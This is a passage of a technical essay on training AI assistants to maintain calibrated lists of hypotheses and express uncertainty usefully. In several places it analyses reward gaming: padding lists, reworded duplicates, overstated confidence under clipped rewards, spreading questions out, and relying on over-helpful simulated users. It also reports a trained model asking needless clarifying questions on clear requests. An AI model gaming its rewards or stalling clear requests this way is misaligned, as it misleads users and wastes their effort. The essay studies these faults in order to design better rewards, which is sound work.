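Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to lists of answers. Qwen3-8B had to reason about several possibilities and then give exactly three different answers, earning 1 point for each correct one. In the version with confidences, they also subtracted a calibration penalty equal to the average squared error of the three confidences.

They used three datasets:

- DDXPlus describes patients and gives a set of plausible diagnoses for each, so several answers can count as correct. The model trained on 25,000 cases.
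- A modified version of HotPotQA has general-knowledge questions with one correct answer each, but with some or all of the relevant paragraphs missing.
- MBPP has short programming tasks that several different programs can solve.

The medical results below are for models trained without the calibration term. Tokens, the word pieces a model generates, are counted over all three answers.

| | Listed diagnoses that were correct | Top diagnosis correct | Tokens |
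|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for three | 31% | 24% | 1,131 |
| Trained on single answers, run three times | 62% | 50% | 1,191 |
| Trained on single answers, asked for three | 67% | 42% | 695 |
| Trained on lists of three | 79% | 42% | 677 |

Puri and colleagues call the first column coverage, but it measures what fraction of the listed diagnoses are correct, so it doesn't show how many correct diagnoses the list misses. The two accuracy columns appear to use different standards, because an answer picked at random from the second row's sets should be right 62% of the time, not 50%. The figures are therefore comparable only within a column.

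Training on lists raised coverage from 62% to 79%, while the accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses caused the same fall, so the list format may be responsible rather than the training. The reward also didn't favor putting the best diagnosis first. Adding the calibration term changed the results little, with coverage at 77% and accuracy at 43%.

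The gain in coverage is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate comparison of list lengths on 5,000 cases, Puri and colleagues report 68% coverage for lists of three. If that figure is the better estimate, coverage was barely higher with training on lists than with only asking for them.

On the HotPotQA questions, the coverage score was .27 for the list-trained model and .17 for three separate runs of the single-answer model. The top answer was right 19% of the time for both models, though again coverage and accuracy are not comparable. The results were strongest in programming, where the average number of correct programs per set rose from 0.98 to 1.35 and the accuracy of the first program rose from 29% to 49%, with fewer than half the tokens.

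On DDXPlus, the calibration term reduced the calibration error for whole sets from 13 points to 2, and for the top diagnosis from 16 points to 1. On HotPotQA, though, the top answer's calibration error was 31 points, compared with 13 for a model trained with RLCR on single answers.

This happened because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%. Fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer, so the total should usually have been far lower. In a medical example, the model gave pulmonary embolism 45%, pneumonia 35% and tuberculosis 20%, which add up to 100% even though pneumonia and tuberculosis both counted as correct. Puri and colleagues had hoped that exploration during training would correct this, but it did not.

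### Padding, duplicates and the residual hypothesis

When only one diagnosis is plausible, a fixed list length still forces the model to name two more. The reward doesn't discourage this, because even an entry with a 1% chance of being right slightly raises the expected reward. In the comparison of list lengths, the share of listed diagnoses that were correct fell from 78% with two entries to 62% with five, although the longer lists contained more correct diagnoses in total.

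A model can also fill a list with the same idea in different words. Puri and colleagues required the answers to differ as text, but their examples of varied diagnoses include both "bronchitis" and "acute bronchitis", and both "pleuritis" and "pleurisy", two names for one condition. Two of three supposedly different programs for comparing the lengths of two numbers convert the numbers to text and count the characters, differing only in where they store the intermediate result. An assistant that gives such a list may look open-minded while considering only one explanation.

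The list also lacks a residual hypothesis to cover answers it doesn't include. When only one answer can be right, the model may leave some probability unassigned, but the score doesn't count that remainder. Suppose each of three answers has a 9% chance, leaving 73% for something else. If the model reports a third for each answer, its expected squared error, summed over the three entries, is only .18 higher than if it had reported 9% for each. With the residual as a fourth entry, which this report would put at zero, the difference is .71. Scoring the residual would therefore give the model a much stronger incentive to report that it may have missed the answer.

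### Confidence that training does not move

A good reward can still fail if the model never produces the behaviour it rewards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models almost always began with high confidence. Fewer than 5% of their responses stated confidence below 50%, and confidence was high even when the answer was wrong.

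RL learns only from the responses a model produces, and the push towards any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it. Suppose an answer is 40% likely to be right, and the model says "90%" in 99 of 100 responses and "40%" in the other. The push towards "40%" is then about 25 times weaker than if the model used both values equally often.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, average calibration improved, but the model became no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. It mostly reported one of a few confidence values. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its confidence fell by only 9.7%.

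Their solution is a round of supervised training before RL, in which the model imitates examples with better confidence values. The model answers each question 50 times. Each response's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If the success rate is 40%, correct responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones get 20%. The training set has equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from every response, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

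This step improved calibration for all five RL methods they tested. With RLCR, the average error fell from 14.5 points to 8.6 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects, while accuracy rose by nearly two points on each. Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler warm-up on mathematics. It also improved calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, so a developer should check for a similar loss.

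Models may habitually make their confidences add up to 100% for a similar reason, since a model that never produces a lower total cannot learn that doing so can earn a higher reward. Examples that leave most of the probability outside the listed hypotheses might help, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these rewards require someone to know which answer was correct, but in many real conversations nobody finds out. Even with an answer key, a strict grader may reject "acute bronchitis" because the key lists "bronchitis". The model then learns to be less confident in correct answers.

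Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, train models to answer questions about images partly without an answer key. They show the model the same question with a clear image and a damaged one, and penalise it unless its confidence is lower for the damaged image, by a margin that increases with the damage. This comparison needs no answer key, and it reduced calibration error while leaving accuracy largely unchanged. Their full method also requires the model to be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones to the same question, which does need a key.

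A similar exercise for the checkout problem would remove the server logs and require the assistant to weight its hypotheses less confidently. This is safe only when the developer knows that the missing evidence was accurate and diagnostic, because removing misleading evidence can rightly increase confidence. For example, without the owner's mistaken report about the date, the assistant should be more confident that the release was to blame.

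Developers should base the main reward on cases that have since been resolved, such as repaired faults and confirmed diagnoses, and hide the outcome from the model. Human ratings are a poor substitute if raters prefer answers that sound certain.

### Probabilities or rankings

In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) question whether confidence needs to match probability. Someone who uses confidence to decide which answers to accept needs right answers to rank above wrong ones. They argue that, in practice, rewards such as RLCR push confidence towards 0% or 100% and lose the differences between answers.

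The CARE method sorts a batch of answers by confidence and finds the largest group of top-ranked answers with an error rate within a chosen limit, such as 5%. The lowest confidence in that group becomes a threshold. Correct answers earn a reward if their confidence is above the threshold, and wrong answers earn one if theirs is below it. The reward grows with the distance from the threshold. CARE repeats this for several error limits and adds a bonus for using varied confidence values.

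On mathematics, users who tolerate a 5% error rate could accept 42.4% of answers from a model trained with CARE, compared with 0.8% from one trained with RLCR. After training on HotpotQA, the figures for other subjects were 23.6% with CARE and 12.3% with RLCR. These are large gains for anyone deciding which answers to pass to a human expert.

CARE is less suitable for a differential list. With a fixed threshold, an assistant earns the most by stating 100% confidence in an answer that is 70% likely to be right, and only the bonus for variety counteracts this. If the assistant multiplies its weights by how much harm a mistake would do, those weights need to be actual probabilities. If it thinks the payment provider is 95% likely to be at fault when the true figure is 52%, it will skip a check worth making, even if it has ranked the causes correctly.

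Squared error is therefore the best of these rewards to try first for a list. The supervised warm-up from Wang and colleagues would complement it, because it changes where training starts without changing the reward. CARE makes more sense as a separate score for choosing which conversations to send to a person.

### A recommended reward

The following reward corrects most of these faults when only one hypothesis can be true. It combines elements of the published methods, but nobody appears to have trained a model on this exact combination.

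- Reward = *T* + *N* − ½ Σ (*r* − *x*)² − .02 × (number of named entries after the first)

Each term has a purpose.

- *T* is 1 if the named hypothesis with the highest weight is correct. It protects the accuracy of the top answer, which fell when Puri and colleagues asked for lists.
- *N* is 1 if the correct hypothesis is anywhere among the named entries. Without credit for naming it, a model could list nonsense, put 100% on the residual and pay no penalty.
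- The squared error covers every weight, including the residual, whose *x* is 1 when none of the named hypotheses is correct. It rewards honest weights and makes a false total of 100% expensive.
- The charge for extra entries discourages padding. The list can have any length, and once it covers about 90% of the probability, adding a hypothesis with less than about a 2% chance no longer pays.

The squared error has a weight of one half because, at full weight, naming another hypothesis can lower the total reward. Suppose the list has one cause at 20% and leaves 80% to the residual. Naming another cause with a 15% chance adds .15 to *N* but also adds about .20 to the squared error. Halving the error reduces that penalty to about .10, so the new entry raises the reward. With a single named answer, the last three terms together equal the RLCR reward.

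For beliefs of .7, .2 and .1, the expected rewards are:

| Report | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| All three causes with honest weights | 1.43 |
| Only the top cause, at 70%, with 30% on the residual | 1.19 |
| Only the top cause, at 100% | 1.10 |
| All three causes at a third each, with the top one picked at random | .96 |
| One absurd cause, with 100% on the residual | 0 |

Before scoring, the grader should merge entries that mean the same thing and add their weights together, but still deduct points for each original entry. In practice, the grader can treat two entries as different if they would lead to different actions or predict different evidence. When several answers can be correct at once, as with the DDXPlus diagnoses, the weights don't need to add up to 100%. The developer should then score each answer separately as a yes-or-no forecast, as Puri and colleagues did.

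The penalty of .02 is a starting value. If it is too high, the model will drop unlikely but dangerous causes, such as a heart attack in a patient who probably has a strained muscle. A developer can exempt such causes from the penalty, or give extra credit for naming them when they turn out to be true. Neither change affects the squared error, so the model still has no incentive to exaggerate how likely these causes are.

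## Train the habit over whole conversations

In a conversation, the assistant has to revise its list of hypotheses after every message, and its questions affect what evidence it gets. If it finds the right cause after ten messages, a single reward at the end doesn't show which message helped. *A²TGPO* (2026), a method for training agents that use software tools over several turns, is motivated by this problem. Developers therefore need training conversations in which new evidence changes the best answer, and a way to assign reward to individual turns.

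### Conversations with a hidden answer

Each training conversation is built from a case whose answer the developer knows but the assistant does not. For *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such conversations from 2,896 published medical case reports. A language model extracted each patient's complaint, history and physical examination, along with a menu of the tests in the report. The assistant sees the complaint, history and examination at the start. When it orders a test, it receives the documented result or a message that the result is unavailable.

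Ordinary exam questions can serve the same purpose. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, had a language model remove details from complete questions and list what it had removed. In their example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. A second model then played the user and revealed only the details the assistant asked for.

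Each case should appear several times, with its evidence in a different order each time. The weights the assistant gives the hypotheses will differ along the way, but the final weights should match, so the developer can measure any gap between them as an error without knowing the correct answer.

The data also needs conversations in which later evidence overturns the first guess, but too many of them will teach the assistant to doubt its first guess by reflex. Suppose the first message makes it 70% likely that a software release caused a fault. In 1,000 realistic conversations that start this way, the release is to blame in 700. If the developer keeps all 300 reversals but only 300 of the others, the release is to blame in half of the remaining conversations. A model trained on this set to give calibrated probabilities will learn to say 50% when the evidence supports 70%.

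The safest method is to draw the hidden answer from realistic base rates and then generate evidence from it. A developer who wants more reversals can choose cases with weak first clues, because the assistant can see that a clue is weak. Choosing cases by their outcomes distorts the weight the assistant learns to give each hypothesis.

Hsu and colleagues' filter carries this risk. They had stronger models work through the cases, writing a ranked differential list at each turn, and cut each conversation after the last turn at which the leading diagnosis was at least as close to the truth as the first guess. If no later turn qualified, they discarded the conversation. This removes bad reasoning but also sound reasoning based on misleading test results, so a model that imitates the remaining conversations may become too confident that its updates lead to the truth. Their other filter looks safer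 because it doesn't use the final answer. It removes turns whose tests had little medical connection to the diagnoses then added to or dropped from the list.

### Imitating an ideal updater

When the developer knows every probability, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly and the model can imitate the program. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with a flight-booking game in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. Users have different preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, which the assistant has to infer from their choices.

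The program starts with 624 equally likely sets of preferences and reweights them after each choice the user makes. Qiu and colleagues trained some models to imitate its recommendations, including the wrong ones. They trained others to imitate a teacher that always recommended what the user would choose. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small older model. Guessing would score 33%.

| Accuracy | Before training | Taught the correct answers | Taught by the Bayesian program |
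|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, after one round | 37% | 50% | 57% |
| Flights, after five rounds | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels, after five rounds | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping, after five rounds | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The program itself scored 58% on flights after one round and 81% after five. The teachers ranked in the same order on every task with two other small models.

A teacher program that makes mistakes works better than a teacher that always gives the correct answer. A likely reason is that nobody could infer the correct answer from one round of evidence, so a model that imitates the always-correct teacher learns to name an answer without grounds. The program bases its guesses only on evidence that the model can also see.

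The skill carried over to hotels and shopping, although the models had trained only on flights. Shopping is the more useful test because real products have too many features for anyone to write an exact Bayesian program. Models trained directly on shopping still did better there than those trained on flights.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on choices by 500 people. The untrained models did fairly well from the start, apparently because most people want similar things, such as low prices, but their performance didn't improve over the rounds. The models taught by the program did improve and consistently beat those taught the correct answers. They also beat the program itself, which did poorly when people's choices contradicted their stated preferences.

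A follow-up paper, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), changed the order of the evidence. The model taught by the program agreed with it 84% of the time in the original order, while the model taught the correct answers agreed with it 69% of the time. Reordering made no significant difference for either model, so passing an order test doesn't show that a model updates well.

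Bayesian teaching trains only part of the habit. The assistant watches choices but never asks a question. The true preferences are also always among the 624 on the program's list, so the assistant gets no practice with a residual hypothesis.

### Reinforcement learning on clinical cases

A model can learn from cases with confirmed diagnoses, even though no one can write an exact Bayesian program for real patients. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did this with hospital records of 2,400 patients who had appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder, colon or pancreas. Their system, LA-CDM, has two agents that share one 7-billion-parameter model. A hypothesis agent names the most likely diagnosis and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. A decision agent reads this and either orders a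 test or gives a final diagnosis.

Training rotates through three goals.

1. The hypothesis agent imitates the correct diagnosis at every stage of each case, including the early stages with little evidence.
2. RL adjusts its confidence with a logarithmic proper scoring rule.
3. RL rewards the decision agent for a correct final diagnosis, penalises a wrong one and subtracts the cost of the tests.

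| | Average accuracy across the four diseases | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| Two untrained agents | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Two trained agents (LA-CDM) | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| A trained model given every result at once | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Before training, the two-agent system did 10 points worse than a single agent, so writing down a hypothesis did not help by itself. After training, in a comparison without the charge for tests, adding the hypothesis agent raised the decision agent's score from 78.5% to 82.3% and increased spending on tests by $18. Training also reduced the hypothesis agent's calibration error from 6.9 points to 3.7.

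This falls short of a differential list. The hypothesis agent names only one diagnosis, and every patient has one of four known diseases, so the system never has to allow for any other. It also sees only the tests that doctors ordered, so the presence of a scan is a clue to what they suspected. The assistant would not have that clue with a new patient.

Later clinical systems cover more diseases. Hsu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate their filtered conversations, which included a ranked list of possible diagnoses at every turn. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 74% on an existing benchmark and from 46% to 69% on a harder set of rare diseases. It beat Baichuan-M3, a far larger model that had produced some of its training data, but GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 81% and 82% on the two tests.

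*TrustMed-RL* (2026) uses RL and deliberately gives no reward for gathering evidence. A fully correct diagnosis scores 1, a wrong one after at least one investigation scores 0, and a wrong one with no investigation scores -0.05. This avoids rewarding needless investigations. But a single investigation, however irrelevant, is enough to escape the penalty, so the rule discourages early commitment only when the model hasn't investigated at all.

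### Rewarding questions against a checklist

Zhao and colleagues reward the questions themselves. A judge model checks each of the assistant's messages against their list of removed details.

| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
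| Last turn: correct answer | 1 |
| Last turn: wrong answer | −1 |
| Last turn: still asking | −2 |

They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on AskBench, their benchmark of incomplete questions. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers given only after the model had obtained every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%, and it asked a needless question in only 3% of conversations.

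The model also became more reluctant to answer clear requests. On a separate set of tasks, it asked clarifying questions on 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. These percentages are consistent with 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop is unsurprising, because every training question had something wrong with it and the reward penalizes answering before the last turn even if the user has already supplied everything.

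The reward can also favour spreading questions out. Suppose a conversation has three turns and the rewards add up. An assistant that asks for everything at once earns 1, then has to ask a pointless question to avoid the −2 penalty, and finishes with 1.2 after a correct answer. One that asks for half the details in each of the first two turns finishes with 2.6. A developer should therefore reward each missing detail only once, let the assistant answer as soon as it has them all, and include requests with no missing details.

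Some of the accuracy figures may be unreliable. On complete medical exam questions, the trained model scored 93.6%, up from 65.3% before training. A version trained to correct users' false claims scored 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. A small model is unlikely to have gained so much medical knowledge by learning to ask questions. Overlap between the training and test questions, or a fault in the grading, seems more likely. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the AskBench results.

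### Credit for each turn

A checklist works when the developer knows in advance what the assistant should ask. A more general method rewards each question by how far the reply moves the assistant towards the truth. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* to train small models on Twenty Questions, in which a player has 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. After each reply, they calculated the probability that the model gave to the secret word.

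- Reward for a turn = log(probability of the true answer after it) − log(probability before it)

Doubling the probability earns the same reward whether it goes from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. Of the words it had not seen in training, a 4-billion-parameter model found 13.3% before RL, 24.4% after RL that rewarded only the outcome, and 33.7% after RL that also rewarded each turn. The reward for each turn worked best at a weight of 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above.

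The method depends on a good estimate of the probability at each turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a review of such methods, describes this dependence as the method's main limitation. If the model being trained supplies the estimate, the estimate changes during training. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen copy of a model instead. *InfoPO* (2026) doesn't need a true answer for this part of its reward, because this part measures how much the user's reply changes the assistant's next action. But a misleading reply can change the next action as much as a helpful one.

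Some questions are useful only because of what they lead to. Asking a shop owner whether the server keeps logs reveals nothing about the fault, but it makes the next question possible. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) therefore scores each question by its immediate gain plus the estimated value of the rest of the conversation. It also caps the immediate gain so one very productive question doesn't dominate training.

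### Scoring every turn

Rewarding changes in probability helps the model choose questions, but it doesn't necessarily reward honest weights along the way. Over three turns, the changes add up to:

- (log *p*₁ − log *p*₀) + (log *p*₂ − log *p*₁) + (log *p*₃ − log *p*₂) = log *p*₃ − log *p*₀

The weights after the first two turns cancel out, so the total depends only on the first and last.

Suppose a home internet connection is failing, and a faulty router and a congested line are equally likely causes. In the first turn, the user reports a symptom that points to the right cause 80% of the time. The second turn adds no evidence, and in the third a test identifies the cause. The table compares three assistants that give different weights to the cause the symptom suggests. Each turn's score is the natural log of the weight on the true cause. All three score zero in the third turn because they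 then put full weight on it.

| Weight after turns 1 and 2 | Total of the changes | Total score if the symptom is right | Total score if it misleads | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | .69 | −.45 | −3.22 | −1.00 |
| 99% (commits early) | .69 | −.02 | −9.21 | −1.86 |
| 50% (ignores the symptom) | .69 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

The changes add up to .69 for all three assistants, whether or not the symptom misleads, but scoring every turn favours the honest one. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proves the general result for an agent that keeps forecasting whether it will succeed. If a strictly proper rule scores every turn and every turn counts towards the total, the agent achieves the best expected total only by giving honest probabilities at every turn. The same argument applies to the weights on a list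 of hypotheses. By default, the paper's method gives early turns more weight (1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in a three-turn conversation), because early errors can affect everything that follows.

The cancellation happens only when training uses the total. Auzina and colleagues credited each turn with its own change, which treats the previous weight as fixed, so honesty would be rewarded again. But they also replaced negative changes with zero, because large negative rewards made training unstable. In the example, an assistant that says 99% after the first turn would then earn .55 on average for that turn, and an honest one .38, because neither is penalized when the symptom misleads. This probably matters less in their game, where they calculated the probabilities from the model's word predictions and rewarded only its questions. An assistant that writes down its own weights could exploit this by overstating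 its confidence.

Scoring every turn can also encourage early commitment if the penalties stop when the assistant answers. The honest assistant expects to lose .50 in each of the first two turns, so it could halve its loss by answering after the first. Raghu and colleagues assume in their proof that the evaluator fixes the weights of the turns in advance, which isn't true if the assistant controls the length of the conversation. The evaluator could fix this by scoring the assistant's last list again for each turn it skipped. The assistant would then lose an average of 1.50 by stopping after the first turn and 1.00 by continuing.

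The checkout problem shows why turns that keep the right hypothesis open should also get credit. The weight on the release, the true cause, fell from .50 to .10 after the owner's mistaken report, stayed there when the assistant added the fraud filter, and rose to .86 after the logs. The changes in log weight are −1.61, 0 and 2.15, so all the credit goes to the turn with the logs. The assistant loses reward for responding sensibly to a plausible report and gets none for keeping the release on the list.

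The reward recommended for lists would correct this if applied at every turn, because it gives credit for naming the true cause. An assistant that deleted the release from its list after the owner's report would lose that credit until it put the release back. The developer can then use the change in log probability, measured by a frozen model, only for rewarding questions, and subtract a penalty for the user's time. Published results support the separate parts, but the combination still needs to be tested.

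### Simulated users who volunteer too much

Training over whole conversations usually requires a simulated user, and if that user is too helpful, the assistant doesn't need to ask good questions. If the assistant asks when the checkout failures began, and the simulated owner also mentions the fraud filter and offers the logs without being asked, a vague question gets as much reward as a precise one.

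An assistant that has learned to rely on simulated users to volunteer facts typically keeps succeeding in training while its questions become fewer or vaguer, then succeeds less often with a user who answers only what it asks. A developer can record whether the assistant asked for each important fact before the user supplied it. Some simulated users should also say they don't know something, or misremember it.

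When Auzina and colleagues replaced their simulated user with two larger models, success stayed between 31% and 38%. This suggests that the choice of simulator mattered little, but the simulated users gave yes-or-no answers, which left them little room to volunteer information.

### Lists that do not drive the answer

An assistant can learn to write an accurate list and then ignore it, as Varshney and Yadav's model did with withdrawn formatting instructions. This shows up in training as lists that improve while the answers do not.

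They largely fixed it with a short round of training on pairs of responses. In most pairs, the preferred response obeyed the current instructions and the rejected one followed a withdrawn instruction. On a test that included unfamiliar types of instruction, the rate of following withdrawn instructions fell from 24.6% to 9.4%, below the 13.0% before any training. The accuracy of the list hardly changed. Training instead on pairs that only contrasted obeying and breaking current instructions raised the rate of following withdrawn ones to 28.4%.

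For a differential list, the rejected response could contain a correct list but act on a hypothesis that the evidence has contradicted. Varshney and Yadav tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on rules that a program can check, so extending their method to differential lists is plausible but untested.

A direct test is to edit the list and check whether the answer changes when it should. Moving most of the weight from the payment provider to the database should change the recommended fix, but an edit that leaves the best action the same should not. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran a similar test inside the flight-booking models. They altered the internal activity that represents a user's preferences and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. The model taught by the Bayesian program passed 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the model taught the correct answers.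 The second result is close to chance, even though that model's internal activity also contained information about the preferences.

The researchers then calculated recommendations directly from the preferences they had read out of each model. This raised agreement with the Bayesian program by 9 points for the model taught the correct answers, but by only 2 for the other model. The model trained on correct answers therefore contained information about preferences that it didn't use in its own recommendations.

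### Gains confined to the training domain

A model may learn the structure of its training cases instead of a general habit. If those cases cover only four diseases, for example, it can learn which scan suits each one without learning how to choose tests for a fifth. It would then improve a lot on held-out cases of the same kind but little or not at all elsewhere. To detect this, a developer needs to evaluate the model on at least one domain that played no part in training, which LA-CDM does not do.

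Auzina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on Twenty Questions. Its success rate was 28.5 percentage points higher on murder mysteries and 11.1 points higher on customer-service problems than that of the model trained on outcomes alone. These results are encouraging, but both tasks still reward finding a hidden answer by asking questions, so they don't show whether the model would stop asking at the right time and write a memo.

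Specialised training can also damage other skills. Varshney and Yadav's full training lowered the Llama model's accuracy on a general instruction-following test from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging its weights with those of the original model recovered most of the loss, but the model then followed withdrawn instructions about as often as it had before training. They suggest mixing ordinary instruction data into every training stage, but they did not try this.

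## Tell the user without endless hedging

A well-trained assistant may track five hypotheses and still need only a line or two to answer. In the checkout problem, the assistant used the server logs to raise the probability that the recent release was the cause to 86%, with 7% left on the payment provider. If reversing the release takes two minutes, the assistant can reply, "The release very likely caused this. I'd reverse it and see if the checkout still fails." The other hypotheses stay in the record in case reversing the release doesn't help.

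Reciting all five would be hedging, which means adding qualifications or alternatives that don't reflect real uncertainty or don't help the user decide. But an assistant that always gives one line will sometimes leave out a doubt the user needed to hear.

### When to mention an alternative

An alternative belongs in the reply if it is probable enough, or dangerous enough, to change what the user should do now. The assistant should mention a 5% chance of a heart attack even when a strained muscle is 90% likely, because the patient needs an ECG instead of rest. It should leave out doubt about which of a payment provider's two data centres has failed if the shop owner would switch providers in either case.

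In borderline cases, the assistant can multiply the alternative's probability by the loss the user would avoid by knowing about it. A 1% chance of wasting 240 minutes justifies at most 2.4 minutes of precautions, so a warning that prompts a ten-minute check isn't worth giving.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, similarly recommends, as a rule of thumb, expressing uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a US intelligence standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), calls for analysts to assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an improbable event could have serious consequences.

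### One question, three answers

Suppose the owner asks what is wrong with the checkout before anyone has looked at the logs. The list has the payment provider at 52%, the database at 25%, the release at 10% and "something else" at 13%.

| Type of answer | What the assistant tells the owner |
|---|---|
| Overcommitted | Your payment provider is down. Switch to the backup provider now. |
| Hedged | Checkout failures can have many causes, including the payment provider, the database, a recent release or something else. It's hard to be sure without more information, so you may want to consult a specialist. |
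| Useful | The payment provider is the leading suspect, but the chance is only about 50%. Check whether it reports an incident before you switch. If it doesn't, look at the database next. I'm relying on your memory that the failures began before the release. If the logs show they began after it, reverse the release first. |

The overcommitted answer will be wrong about half the time. It also leaves out a ten-minute check that would save the owner about 22 minutes on average, based on the earlier figures.

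The hedged answer contains nothing false, but the owner still doesn't know what to do. The answer treats every cause alike, much like an even split of probability, which a proper scoring rule penalises.

The useful answer mentions the database because the owner should look there if the provider reports no incident. The release, at 10%, would normally be left out, but that estimate is low only because of the owner's recollection. The answer therefore includes the assumption that the recollection is right, along with the observation that would disprove it. The logs later showed that the recollection was wrong.

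### How people respond to expressed doubt

Microsoft's design guidance suggests phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to stop people relying too much on AI. It also warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users. In the experiment behind this suggestion, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI, and the others saw AI answers, four right and four wrong. For two of the groups with AI, a random half of the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's unclear, but it seems…".

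| | AI without doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and were more accurate. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects on both, and neither effect was significant. People without AI did at least as well as everyone else, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

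Because the doubt was random, it didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so it probably helped by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, when the AI expressed doubt, people were about 8 points more accurate on its wrong answers but 3 points less accurate on its right ones. If those effects stayed the same for a better assistant, random doubt would lower people's overall accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. These estimates are exploratory and imprecise, but they suggest that indiscriminate doubt is more useful when the assistant is often wrong.

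Leaving out doubt can also mislead users. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to represent their uncertainty, and warned that people may rely too heavily on wrong answers as a result.

### What the model knows and what people think it knows

People can learn little from a fluent explanation about how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 301 people each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see.

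The models' internal probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 75% to 78% of comparisons. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the models opened their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident in an answer when it was worded more confidently. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding a paragraph of background can therefore make people more likely to believe a doubtful answer, even though the answer is no more reliable.

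Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the responses in which the two already matched, so participants never used a system that chose its words this way. For those responses, people's confidence was better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

But people's own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. In the medical experiment, people could search the web, and first-person doubt did improve their answers. Doubt seems most useful when people can act on it, which is a good reason to give the shop owner a specific check along with the 50%.

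### Words and numbers for probability

Intelligence agencies have long struggled with vague phrases such as "probably true" (Heuer's example). Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

ODNI deals with this by giving each term a range.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
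|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The standard strongly encourages analysts to take all their terms from the same column. It also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence, and forbids combining the two in one sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could leave a reader unsure whether "high" describes the likelihood or the confidence.

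Analysts may not use the scale much. One analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments argues in The Cipher Brief that the scale is restrictive and cumbersome, and says only a tiny percentage of those assessments used it. The analyst uses "quite unlikely" to mean a probability below 30%, whereas "unlikely" on the scale can mean up to 45%.

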